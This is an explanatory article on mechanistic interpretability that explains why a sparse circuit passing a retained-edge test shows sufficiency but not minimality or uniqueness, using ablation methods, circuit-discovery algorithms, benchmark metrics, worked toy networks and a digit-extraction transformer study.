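# What a sparse sufficient circuit establishes in interpretability, and why it is not a minimal or unique explanation

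## Circuits, retained-edge tests, and the meaning of sufficient, minimal and unique

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers change the numbers inside a trained network and observe how its behaviour changes. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that they propose as the explanation of one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. To test a circuit, they usually switch off the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the conditions of that experiment.

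A result like this doesn't justify speaking of "the" circuit for a task, as people often do. A sufficient circuit can contain parts that contribute nothing. A smaller circuit might pass the same experiment, and so might one of the same size that shares almost no parts with it. The network might even behave the same if you remove only the circuit. Each of these possibilities needs its own test.

### From a transformer to a graph

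Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream, and two kinds of component add to it. An attention head mixes in information from other positions in the text. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

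h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, and each further term is the contribution of one layer's heads or MLP block. The network uses the last vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Because each component takes in a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can treat every term of that sum as a separate connection and change it for one recipient only. This turns the network into a computational graph. The nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the final output, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that takes in its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model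 used throughout this literature. A graph with individual neurons as nodes would give a different set of candidate circuits for the same network.

### The retained-edge evaluation, step by step

Evaluating a circuit starts with choosing a behaviour, a set of inputs that elicit it, and a measure. In indirect object identification, a standard example, the network should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A natural measure is the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", averaged over many such sentences. To compare the whole output, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the full model's probability distribution over next tokens and Q is the circuit's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

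Next the researcher decides what the edges outside the circuit will carry, since something has to stand in for the values they normally transmit. The options are:

- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never produce in normal use.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the component's output on another, counterfactual input, for instance the same sentence with different names.

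Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation erase only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If the counterfactual sentence uses the same template with new names, the replaced edges still carry the information that the sentence needs a person's name at the end. A circuit that passes such a test accounts for the choice between names, but it may leave out the components that detect that a name is needed. The replacement values therefore help define the behaviour under study, and changing them can shift a circuit's score considerably.

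The researcher first runs the network on the counterfactual sentence and stores the output of every component. The researcher then runs it on the original sentence, and each component receives the newly computed outputs of earlier components along the circuit's edges and the stored values along all other edges. Information about the original sentence can therefore reach the output only through the circuit. The reverse procedure runs the network on the counterfactual sentence and patches the original values into the circuit's nodes. It is looser because, as Miller and colleagues note, the patched signal can spread through edges outside the circuit. Some studies also keep every outgoing edge of any node that the circuit uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from keeping only the selected edges.

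The last step compares the result with the full model. A common score is the proportion of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the chosen measure, m(C) is its value with only the circuit's edges retained, m(M) is its value for the full model, and m(∅) is its value with every edge ablated. Suppose the average logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the fully ablated model and 2.9 for the circuit. Then f = (2.9 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the logit difference lost when every edge is ablated. Barez and colleagues define a sufficiency score without the baseline, m(C)/m(M), which here gives 0.83. The two scores differ more when the fully ablated model still performs fairly well. If m(∅) were 2.0, an empty circuit would score 0 on the recovery formula and 0.57 on the plain ratio.

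The formula does not set a threshold for whether 0.85 is good enough. The value of f can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, some components lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can have a larger logit difference than the full model, which puts f above 1. An average can also hide failures. If the denominators are equal, 1.3 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the other half average to 0.85. Even f = 1 on every input shows only that the circuit and the model have the same logit difference between the two names. They could still assign quite different probabilities to other tokens.

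### Five different claims

A circuit is sufficient only relative to a particular choice of graph, inputs, ablation, measure and threshold. The stronger properties in the table below are relative to the same choices.

| Claim | Meaning | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is sufficient | Its retained edges meet the threshold | One retained-edge evaluation |
| A part is individually necessary | Removing that part alone, from a stated starting point, destroys the behaviour | Ablate the part, starting from the full model or from the circuit |
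| The circuit is subset-minimal | It is sufficient and none of its proper subsets is | Retained-edge evaluation of every proper subset |
| The circuit is smallest | It is sufficient and no sufficient circuit has fewer parts, though others may tie with it | A search through all smaller circuits in the graph, or a proof |
| The circuit is unique | No other circuit meets the stated criteria | A search for rivals, where a single find settles the matter |

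Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. The full model is a subset of itself and recovers all of its own behaviour, so f is exactly 1 for every task. A retained-edge result becomes informative when the circuit is also sparse, because most sparse subsets of a large network recover almost none of its behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' method kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, about 0.2%, for the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. That so few edges can do this is a finding about the network, and earlier researchers had already identified all 68 by hand. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random circuits of the same size, which shows how high a circuit that sparse could score by chance.

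Whether a link is necessary depends on whether it is removed from the circuit alone or from the full model. Suppose a network has two pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and a circuit contains one of them. Every link of that pathway may be individually necessary within the circuit, but none is necessary within the full model, because the other pathway still produces the behaviour. The complement test checks whether the model needs the circuit as a whole by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, note that a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere, or necessary without being sufficient if it performs one indispensable step of a longer computation. A retained-edge evaluation cannot distinguish a circuit that the network depends on from a duplicate.

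Minimality is where one-at-a-time tests mislead most. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the point with a toy network of six components, whose output is the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of all six. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel. The network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its components compute:

- v₁ = x₂
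- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The equal pairs cancel, so the full network outputs x₂. We count a circuit as sufficient if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs when the removed components are set to 0.

A circuit can be far from subset-minimal even when every part is individually necessary. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is sufficient, and removing any one member makes the output wrong, either because some component loses its partner or, if v₁ is removed, because nothing else carries x₂. Someone who ablated the five parts one at a time would find each necessary and might call the circuit minimal. But v₁ alone gives the right output, so the other four can be removed together.

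The pair {v₂, v₄} gives x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither member works alone. The pair is therefore subset-minimal, even though it is twice the size of {v₁} and shares nothing with it. The five subset-minimal circuits are {v₁} and the four pairs that join v₂ or v₃ to v₄ or v₅. Because {v₁} is the unique smallest circuit but only one of these five, a claim of uniqueness needs to state its criteria.

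One can check all 64 subsets in a toy network, but the 68-edge circuit from GPT-2 Small has about 3 × 10²⁰ proper subsets. Showing that it is the smallest sufficient circuit would also require considering circuits that use the other 32,000 or so edges. A second sufficient circuit would disprove uniqueness, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too limited.

### How researchers find circuits

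Most automated methods remove edges greedily, score them by gradients, or learn a mask over them. Greedy removal is the most direct. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph G and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn and ablates one on trial. If H is the graph that remains so far and H_new is H without the edge on trial, ACDC removes the edge for good when

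D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

that is, when the removal raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ.

The rule limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each add slightly less than τ could together add almost 1,000τ, so a low τ does not guarantee a sufficient circuit, and the final circuit still needs its own evaluation. The order in which edges are tested can also matter, because each decision depends on which edges have already been removed. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues found that the results changed with the order in which ACDC visited the edges.

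An edge kept early on might become removable after other edges are removed, so it can help to repeat the pass. Hadad and colleagues show that repeating passes until no single removal preserves sufficiency gives a circuit whose parts are all individually necessary. The number of tests this takes grows with the square of the number of parts. The resulting circuit can still be much larger than the smallest sufficient one. In the toy network, only v₆ can be removed from the full network without changing the output, and after that no other part can be removed on its own. Greedy removal under the exact test therefore stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, whatever the order, and never reaches the smaller sufficient circuit {v₁}.

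ACDC runs the network once for each edge it tries, which is slow in large models. Gradient methods estimate all the effects at once. Edge attribution patching approximates the effect of ablating an edge by taking the difference between the edge's values on the original and counterfactual inputs and multiplying it by the gradient of the measure with respect to the edge's value. This scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges. The approximation treats the network as linear. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, improves it by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

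Even exact scores can miss redundant pathways, because each score measures the effect of removing a single edge from an otherwise intact network. If two pathways can each produce the behaviour, ablating either one leaves the output unchanged, so both can score near zero even though ablating them together would destroy the behaviour. The scores are also noisy. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed them on ten resamples of the data for the indirect object task in GPT-2 and found that 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score within a size limit. In early experiments, this raised the total scores significantly, but the recovered behaviour did not improve to match. A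 circuit that is optimal by its edge scores need not be the smallest sufficient one, and Nikankin and colleagues call finding circuits that are both faithful and as small as possible an open challenge.

Mask learning evaluates all the parts jointly. The researcher freezes the network, gives each edge or weight an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and trains these numbers by gradient descent to keep the desired output while a penalty pushes them towards 0. At the end, each number is set to 0 or 1. Chang and Bergen used this method to isolate subsets of language models' weights that reproduce next-word predictions based on the current word alone. Their training loss was the cross-entropy between those predictions and the masked model's output, plus λ times the average mask value, and a larger λ gave a sparser result. In Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter language model, they kept 0.17% of the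 non-embedding weights and set the rest to zero. The masked model's token-by-token losses correlated at 0.96 with those of the current-word predictions.

Because mask training optimises sufficiency directly, it can also create sufficiency where the network has learned nothing. Conmy and colleagues applied several search methods to networks whose trained weights they had reset, leaving no learned behaviour to find. All the methods did better on the trained networks, but a mask-learning method still made some progress on the reset ones, and it made more with zero ablation than with resampling. They took this as a sign that such methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

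### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

Gradient scores and masks let a researcher choose the circuit's size, so one method may look better than another merely because its circuits are bigger. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It plots the recovery f at each size k and summarises the curve in two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. To put node and edge methods on one scale, the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

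Exceeding the full model's effect raises a circuit's CPR but counts as an error in CMD, so CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit behaves as the model does. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, a version of edge attribution with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.85, which means that its circuits, averaged over sizes, recover almost twice the full model's effect. These circuits do the task well but are poor copies of the model. When edges are ranked by the size of their effect in either direction, the same method has a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) have since used the measure.

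A low CMD is limited evidence about sparse circuits, because CMD is an area over k, the fraction of edges kept, on a linear scale. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges cover four fifths of that scale, and circuits with less than 1% cover a hundredth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.014, level with the best results on the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues present their treatment of minimality mainly as a way to compare methods, not as an absolute measure.

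They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task, so that they could compare the edges each method found with the true ones. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method scored 0.81. It also had a CMD of 0.03 or less on the same task in all four of the benchmark's ordinary language models.

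## Small networks worked by hand: why sufficiency leaves several answers

A benchmark that scores methods against one true circuit assumes that only one exists. In a network with only a few parts, you can check this by listing every possible circuit and testing each one. Several often pass, even when the test is exact.

### Two copies of the same input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, contains about the simplest case there is. An input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is Y = A ∨ B ("A or B"), which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. Since both nodes copy X, Y always equals X.

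Two nodes allow four circuits. With zero ablation of whatever lies outside the circuit, they give:

- ∅: Y = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, which is wrong whenever X = 1
- {A}: Y = X ∨ 0 = X
- {B}: Y = 0 ∨ X = X
- {A, B}: Y = X ∨ X = X

{A}, {B} and {A, B} are all sufficient, with no error. {A, B} is not subset-minimal, because you can remove either node. {A} and {B} are both subset-minimal, because the only smaller circuit is the empty one, which is not sufficient. They tie as the smallest sufficient circuits, yet share no nodes. The behaviour survives if you ablate either node and keep the other, so neither is individually necessary in the full network.

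This is overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. The term comes from the philosophy of causation. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), it usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In one example there, Bob dies of poison that both Jane and Julie gave him. If either dose alone was enough to kill him, he would still have died without the other. Asking whether he would have survived without a given dose therefore identifies neither as a cause of his death. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability has inherited this problem because most of its causal methods change a component and look for a change in the output.

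A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but doesn't distinguish {A} from {B}. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that doesn't depend on node names must give {A} and {B} the same score. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, since both circuits match the network perfectly.

### Changing the question

The tie depends on what the researcher asks of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by defining an interpretability task as three choices:

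- a distribution μ over queries, which are well-defined questions about the network, such as what it outputs when A is set to 1
- a set of admissible explanations, here the four circuits
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

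The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest score. The retained-edge evaluation above uses a single query, the network's output without intervention. Three circuits score 0 and the empty circuit scores p, so the task is not identifiable.

Four more queries each fix one node at 0 or 1, regardless of X. If the node is in the circuit, the circuit's copy takes the same value. If not, the node is already ablated, so the circuit doesn't change. The table gives the probability that each circuit's output differs from the network's.

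| Query | Network's output | ∅ | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | p | p | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | p | 0 | p | 0 |

When A is set to 1 and X is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit {B} outputs 0. When A is set to 0, the network still outputs X through B, but {A} outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1. Only {A, B} matches the network on all five queries. If the queries have equal weight, {A} and {B} each score 0.2 and {A, B} scores 0, so the task is now identifiable.

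The winning circuit is the one that a preference for small circuits had ruled out. The interventions show that the output responds to both A and B, but they don't settle which is the real pathway.

The choice of interventions also needs care. Suppose a researcher only sets A to 1. Then {A} and {A, B} have no error but {B} does, so a preference for small circuits selects {A}. A researcher who only sets B to 1 would select {B} by the same reasoning. Both would get a unique answer, but it would reflect which node they happened to test.

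Adding queries can only shrink the set of error-free explanations, so richer queries are the main remedy for overdetermination. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the redundant pathways, and a pathway may be redundant on only some inputs. When explanations remain tied, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them (here, that either pathway suffices) instead of picking one.

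### Five edges and a pass mark

Rival circuits don't have to be copies of each other. Suppose a network has five edges, which add 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one, for a full margin of 12. An ablated edge adds nothing, so a circuit's margin is the sum of what its edges add. A circuit passes if its margin is at least 6, half of the full model's.

Of the 32 possible circuits, 17 pass and eight are subset-minimal. One of the eight consists of both 3s and another of all three 2s, each with a margin of 6. The other six combine one 3 with two 2s for a margin of 7, and removing any edge from one of these makes it fail.

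Unlike the two-copy network, this one has a single smallest circuit, {3, 3}. But {2, 2, 2} has the same margin, shares no edge with it, and supplies the other half of the full model's 12. Being smallest doesn't make {3, 3} more responsible for the behaviour. No edge is individually necessary in the full model, since removing one leaves at least 9. (*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a general version for transformers, under a linear approximation: if two edge sets with little overlap make matching contributions to the output, both preserve the model's accuracy.)

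Which circuit a researcher reports can depend on the order of the search. If greedy removal visits the 3s first, the margin falls from 12 to 9 to 6, no 2 can then be removed, and the search ends at {2, 2, 2}. If it visits the 2s first, the margin falls to 10, 8 and 6, and the search ends at {3, 3}. If the first two edges are a 3 and a 2, the margin falls to 7 and the search ends with one 3 and two 2s. Of the 120 possible orders, 36 (30%) end at {3, 3}, the smallest circuit, 12 at {2, 2, 2} and 72 at one of the mixed circuits.

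The pass mark matters as much as the order:

| Pass mark | Subset-minimal circuits | Edges in each | Individually necessary in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 2 or 3 | None |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | None |
| 11 | 1 | 5 | All |

At 9, the network remains sufficient if any one of its five edges is removed, but not if two are. Each of the five minimal circuits omits a different edge, so any two of them share three of the five edges, an overlap of 0.6. All five tie as the smallest, and greedy removal drops whichever edge it visits first. At 11, no edge can be removed.

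Raising the pass mark reduces the ambiguity here, but only the whole network finally becomes unique, and it is not useful as a sparse explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest considering a frontier, the best performance available at each circuit size. For this network, the best margins for one to five edges are 3, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The frontier avoids an arbitrary pass mark, but it omits {2, 2, 2}, which falls below the best three-edge margin of 8.

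### Edges that cancel

In both networks so far, adding an edge to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues call a sufficiency criterion with this property monotonic, and prove that under such a criterion a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

Monotonicity also lets one-at-a-time removals prove minimality. Suppose a circuit fails whenever any one edge is removed, but some smaller circuit inside it passes. The smaller circuit lacks at least one edge of the larger one. If we add back every other missing edge, the result still passes by monotonicity. But this result is the larger circuit with one edge removed, which we assumed fails. So no smaller circuit inside the larger one can pass.

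The argument fails when edges can cancel. Suppose three edges contribute +6, +5 and −5, for a full output of 6, and a circuit passes if its output differs from that by at most 1. Removing the +6 edge leaves 0, removing the +5 edge leaves 1, and removing the −5 edge leaves 11. None of these passes, so each edge is individually necessary in the full network, and greedy removal keeps all three in any order.

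Yet the +6 edge alone outputs exactly 6, and the +5 edge alone outputs 5, which just passes. These are two smallest circuits with no edge in common, and no sequence of successful single removals leads to either. Reaching {+6} requires removing the +5 and −5 edges together. One-at-a-time tests failed in the same way on the XOR network in the previous section, but here addition and a tolerance are enough to cause the failure. A one-sided pass mark of "at least 5" would let the search drop the −5 edge, but only by accepting {+6, +5}, whose output of 11 is nearly twice the full model's.

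Contributions also cancel in real models, where some components lower the score of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can appear to recover full performance because it omits those components along with half of the helpful ones. The +5 edge is a small example, since it recovers 83% of the output without the largest contributor.

### AND, OR and addition

Whether a test finds a part depends on how the network combines that part with others, and on which run the test starts from. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways a node can combine inputs from two others. Under AND, the node affects the output only if both inputs are present. Under OR, either input gives the full effect. Under addition, each input contributes its own share.

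Ordinary network components can compute AND, OR and addition. Suppose two attention heads each output 1, so their sum x is 2 with both present, 1 with one ablated and 0 with both ablated. An MLP block commonly uses ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x − 1) computes AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes OR, and ReLU(x) adds the heads' outputs.

A researcher can test the two inputs in either direction. In noising, she runs the network on the original ("clean") input and replaces one value with its counterpart from the counterfactual ("corrupted") input, to check whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, she runs the network on the corrupted input and restores one clean value, to check whether the behaviour comes back. In the table, a clean input counts as 1 and a corrupted one as 0.

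| Combination | Corrupt one input of a clean run | Restore one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0: finds both inputs | 0 → 0: finds neither |
| OR | 1 → 1: finds neither | 0 → 1: finds both inputs |
| Addition | 2 → 1: finds both inputs | 0 → 1: finds both inputs |

Heimersheim and Nanda contrast AND and OR gates to argue that the two directions are not symmetric. They suggest that backup heads, which take over when another head is ablated, behave like the inputs of an OR gate.

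Most circuit discovery methods corrupt clean values, so they have trouble with OR. When Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with an OR of two heads, ACDC found only one of them, because it prunes the first input it visits and then has to keep the second. A gradient-based method found neither, because with both heads present, x is 2, where 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat, so a small change in either head has no effect.

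Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to predict "Prize". Corrupting any of the word embeddings, the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Restoring the clean value of just one of these components brings the prediction back only if that component is the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything upstream. The neuron is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but a circuit that kept only the neuron and corrupted its inputs would fail a retained-edge evaluation.

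The three patterns also explain why a network can have many equally small circuits. Chen and colleagues derive that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every AND edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each OR. A network with ten separate two-input ORs would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits, although they might share most of their edges. Under the complement test, the choice is among AND edges instead, because a circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must contain every OR edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each AND.

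To look for these patterns in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues ran both a corrupting and a restoring search for circuits on the indirect object task. They labelled edges AND if only the corrupting search found them, OR if only the restoring search did, and additive if both did. They then measured the effect of pairs of edges on the output, in KL divergence. For an AND pair, the effect was 0.50 with both edges in place and at most 0.04 with one. For an OR pair it was 0.28 with both and 0.27 with one, and for an additive pair 0.65 with both and 0.32 or 0.36 with one. These results partly follow from the labelling, which already depends on what happens when a single edge changes. The sources of the OR edges are better evidence, because the OR edges into a node came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of duplicates.

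Combining the two searches made the most difference to the gradient method, which otherwise misses both inputs of an OR. After a 500-edge circuit was removed from the model, task accuracy was 61% if the method had only corrupted clean values and 38% if it had also restored them. For ACDC the figures were 53% and 51%. Combining the searches also made the circuits more repeatable. With a mask-learning method, 500-edge circuits from two runs with different random seeds differed by about 45 fewer edges on average.

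These labels still depend on the measure. In the five-edge network, the edges' contributions simply add. With a pass mark of 11, removing any single edge causes a failure, as it would for an AND. If the pass mark is 6, the network passes after any single removal, as it would for an OR, but restoring one edge to a fully ablated network gives a margin of at most 3, which fails. At that pass mark, neither removing nor restoring single edges identifies any of the five. Measuring the margin reveals all of them, since each removal lowers it by 2 or 3. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploration, and warn that accuracy can hide important contributors that don't cross a threshold by themselves.

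The three patterns also don't cover every case, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Changing one input of a two-input XOR, in either direction, changes its output, so the procedure would label the XOR's edges additive.

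## A transformer that extracts digits: a sparse circuit tested by its retained connections

You can list every circuit in a five-edge network, but a trained transformer has far too many, so researchers search for one and test what they find. Darade and Thorat (2026) did this in *Represented Is Not Computed* with small transformers they trained on one arithmetic task. They also ran patching experiments on the same networks. These experiments don't depend on the circuit, so they make it easier to see what the circuit adds.

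### The task and the models

Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D. The model has to give the digit at that position when you write N in base B, counting positions from 0 at the right. In other words, the answer is the coefficient of B^D in the base-B expansion of N:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. If N = 255 and B = 16, then 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, so the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1. For D = 2, 255/256 rounds down to 0, which the model writes as 00 because every answer has two decimal characters.

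The numbers run from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random seeds. For each model, they reserved 100 numbers and 5 bases for validation, and another 100 numbers and 5 bases for testing. Each test prompt pairs a test number with a test base. The training data never include that pair, but they do include the same number with other bases and the same base with other numbers. On average, the models gave the exact answer to 99.83% of test prompts, and two of the three made no mistakes.

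### How the search chose a circuit

Each character of a prompt such as "N255B16D1O" is a separate token with its own residual stream, and only attention moves information from one stream to another. A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The two output positions are the final "O", where the model predicts the first answer digit, and the position of that digit, where it predicts the second.

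The candidate parts of the circuit are attention routes. Darade and Thorat use "relation" for a pair of positions where one reads from the other, and "layer-edge" for that relation at a single layer. A layer-edge covers all 12 attention heads in its layer. The MLP blocks are not candidates and stay on throughout.

The search works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a destination, starting with the two output positions, and an earlier position as a candidate source.
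2. Mask the relation between them at layer 0, then at layers 0 and 1, then at layers 0 to 2, and so on. Each time, measure how many validation prompts the model still answers exactly. All other relations stay on.
3. Keep the relation if accuracy falls by more than 2 percentage points. Extend it to deeper layers while masking each one costs at least another 20% of that first drop, and stop after two layers in a row that don't.
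4. Treat the source of every kept relation as a new destination, and repeat.

Unlike ACDC, this search restores each relation before masking the next, so its result depends much less on the order of the tests. But when two relations are redundant, it can miss both, as the gradient methods can.

For the kept-only test, the authors combined the kept relations into one circuit per model, masked all the other candidates at once, and measured accuracy on the test prompts. They had used only the validation prompts to determine the circuit, so a high test score can't come from fitting the circuit to the test prompts.

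Unlike the ablations described earlier, the masking sets an attention score to −10⁹ before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights that sum to 1. The masked position's weight becomes 0, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1. *WISH* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, shows that they all increase by the same factor, so that a weight a becomes a / (1 − m), where m is the total weight removed. For example, if a position splits its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 between three others and you mask the first, the remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

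### What the kept-only result supports

The kept circuits answered 93.40% of test prompts exactly, using 28.33% of the candidate relations and 20.25% of the layer-edges. The three models' circuits scored about 90.8%, 91.7% and 97.7%. All three are sufficient if the pass mark is 90%, but only one is if it is 95%. The authors set no pass mark and describe the circuits as preserving most of the performance. That description is fair, although the error rate rises from about one prompt in 600 to one in 15.

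"Sparse" has a limited meaning here. All the MLP blocks remain, and each relation bundles 12 heads, so 20% of these layer-edges isn't comparable with the 0.2% of edges that ACDC kept in GPT-2 Small. The paper also gives no results for random circuits of the same size. These would probably do badly, because the D digit is the last character before the first output position, and its value can only reach the first answer digit if that output position reads it directly. A random choice of 28% of the relations would usually omit that connection.

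Darade and Thorat don't break down the 6.4 points of lost accuracy, but their methods suggest several causes. One is that small losses add up. The search discards a relation whose removal alone lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, and four of these could explain the whole loss if their effects add. The rule for deeper layers can be stricter. For example, if a relation's first drop is 30 points, a later layer counts only if it lowers accuracy by at least another 6.

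Redundancy is another likely cause. In a separate experiment, the authors masked the output positions' attention to the D digit at different sets of layers and left everything else on:

| Layers masked | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Masking layers 0–1 causes a 27-point drop and masking layers 2–9 causes a 9-point drop, but masking all of them causes a 68-point drop, almost twice the sum. The early and late layers partly compensate for each other, so masking either set alone understates their joint importance. If different relations also compensate for each other, the search could discard several that matter together.

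Some of the loss may also come from the test itself. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that keeping a small subset and ablating everything else pushes a model far from its normal operation, by an amount that depends on the subset but not on whether it is the real circuit. Masking most of the attention routes at once and amplifying the rest could well have this effect. Repeating the test with the attention weights unchanged, but with values from other prompts in the discarded routes, would show how much of the loss comes from masking.

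The authors describe their method as a search for a sufficient circuit, and say it proves neither minimality nor uniqueness. The method never tries to remove anything from the finished circuit, so it can't prove minimality. It also keeps every relation from layer 0 upwards, even though masking layer 0 of the D route in the full model didn't hurt performance. That layer-edge may well be removable from the circuit too. The smallest of the three circuits has 17 relations, so 17 further runs would show whether any single relation can be removed. Proving that no smaller set of these relations works would require testing all 131,071 proper subsets, which is probably feasible for a model this small. Testing at the level of individual layer-edges would involve far more subsets.

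### Agreement across seeds and thresholds

Two of the three circuits contain the same 18 relations, and the third lacks only the one from the base's tens digit to the first output position. If each search had picked 28% of the relations at random, the three circuits would share only about 4% of their combined relations, so the agreement is not a coincidence. It is good evidence that this training setup reliably produces networks in which this search finds these relations.

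Agreement across networks is not evidence that each network has only one sufficient circuit. In the earlier example, five edges contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to a margin, and the pass mark is 6. A search that removes each edge by itself and keeps those whose removal lowers the margin by more than 2.5 returns the two 3s. It would return them in a hundred such networks, even though the three 2s also total 6 in every one. Repeating the search can't reveal this alternative, because its rule excludes the 2s.

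Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a discovered circuit reflects the discovery procedure as well as the model. Using one procedure for all three seeds therefore doesn't test how much the procedure affects the circuit. That effect can be large. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports repeated runs of a mask-learning method on the indirect object task in GPT-2. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34 when the method matched the model's full output distribution, and 0.06 when it only optimised the task answer.

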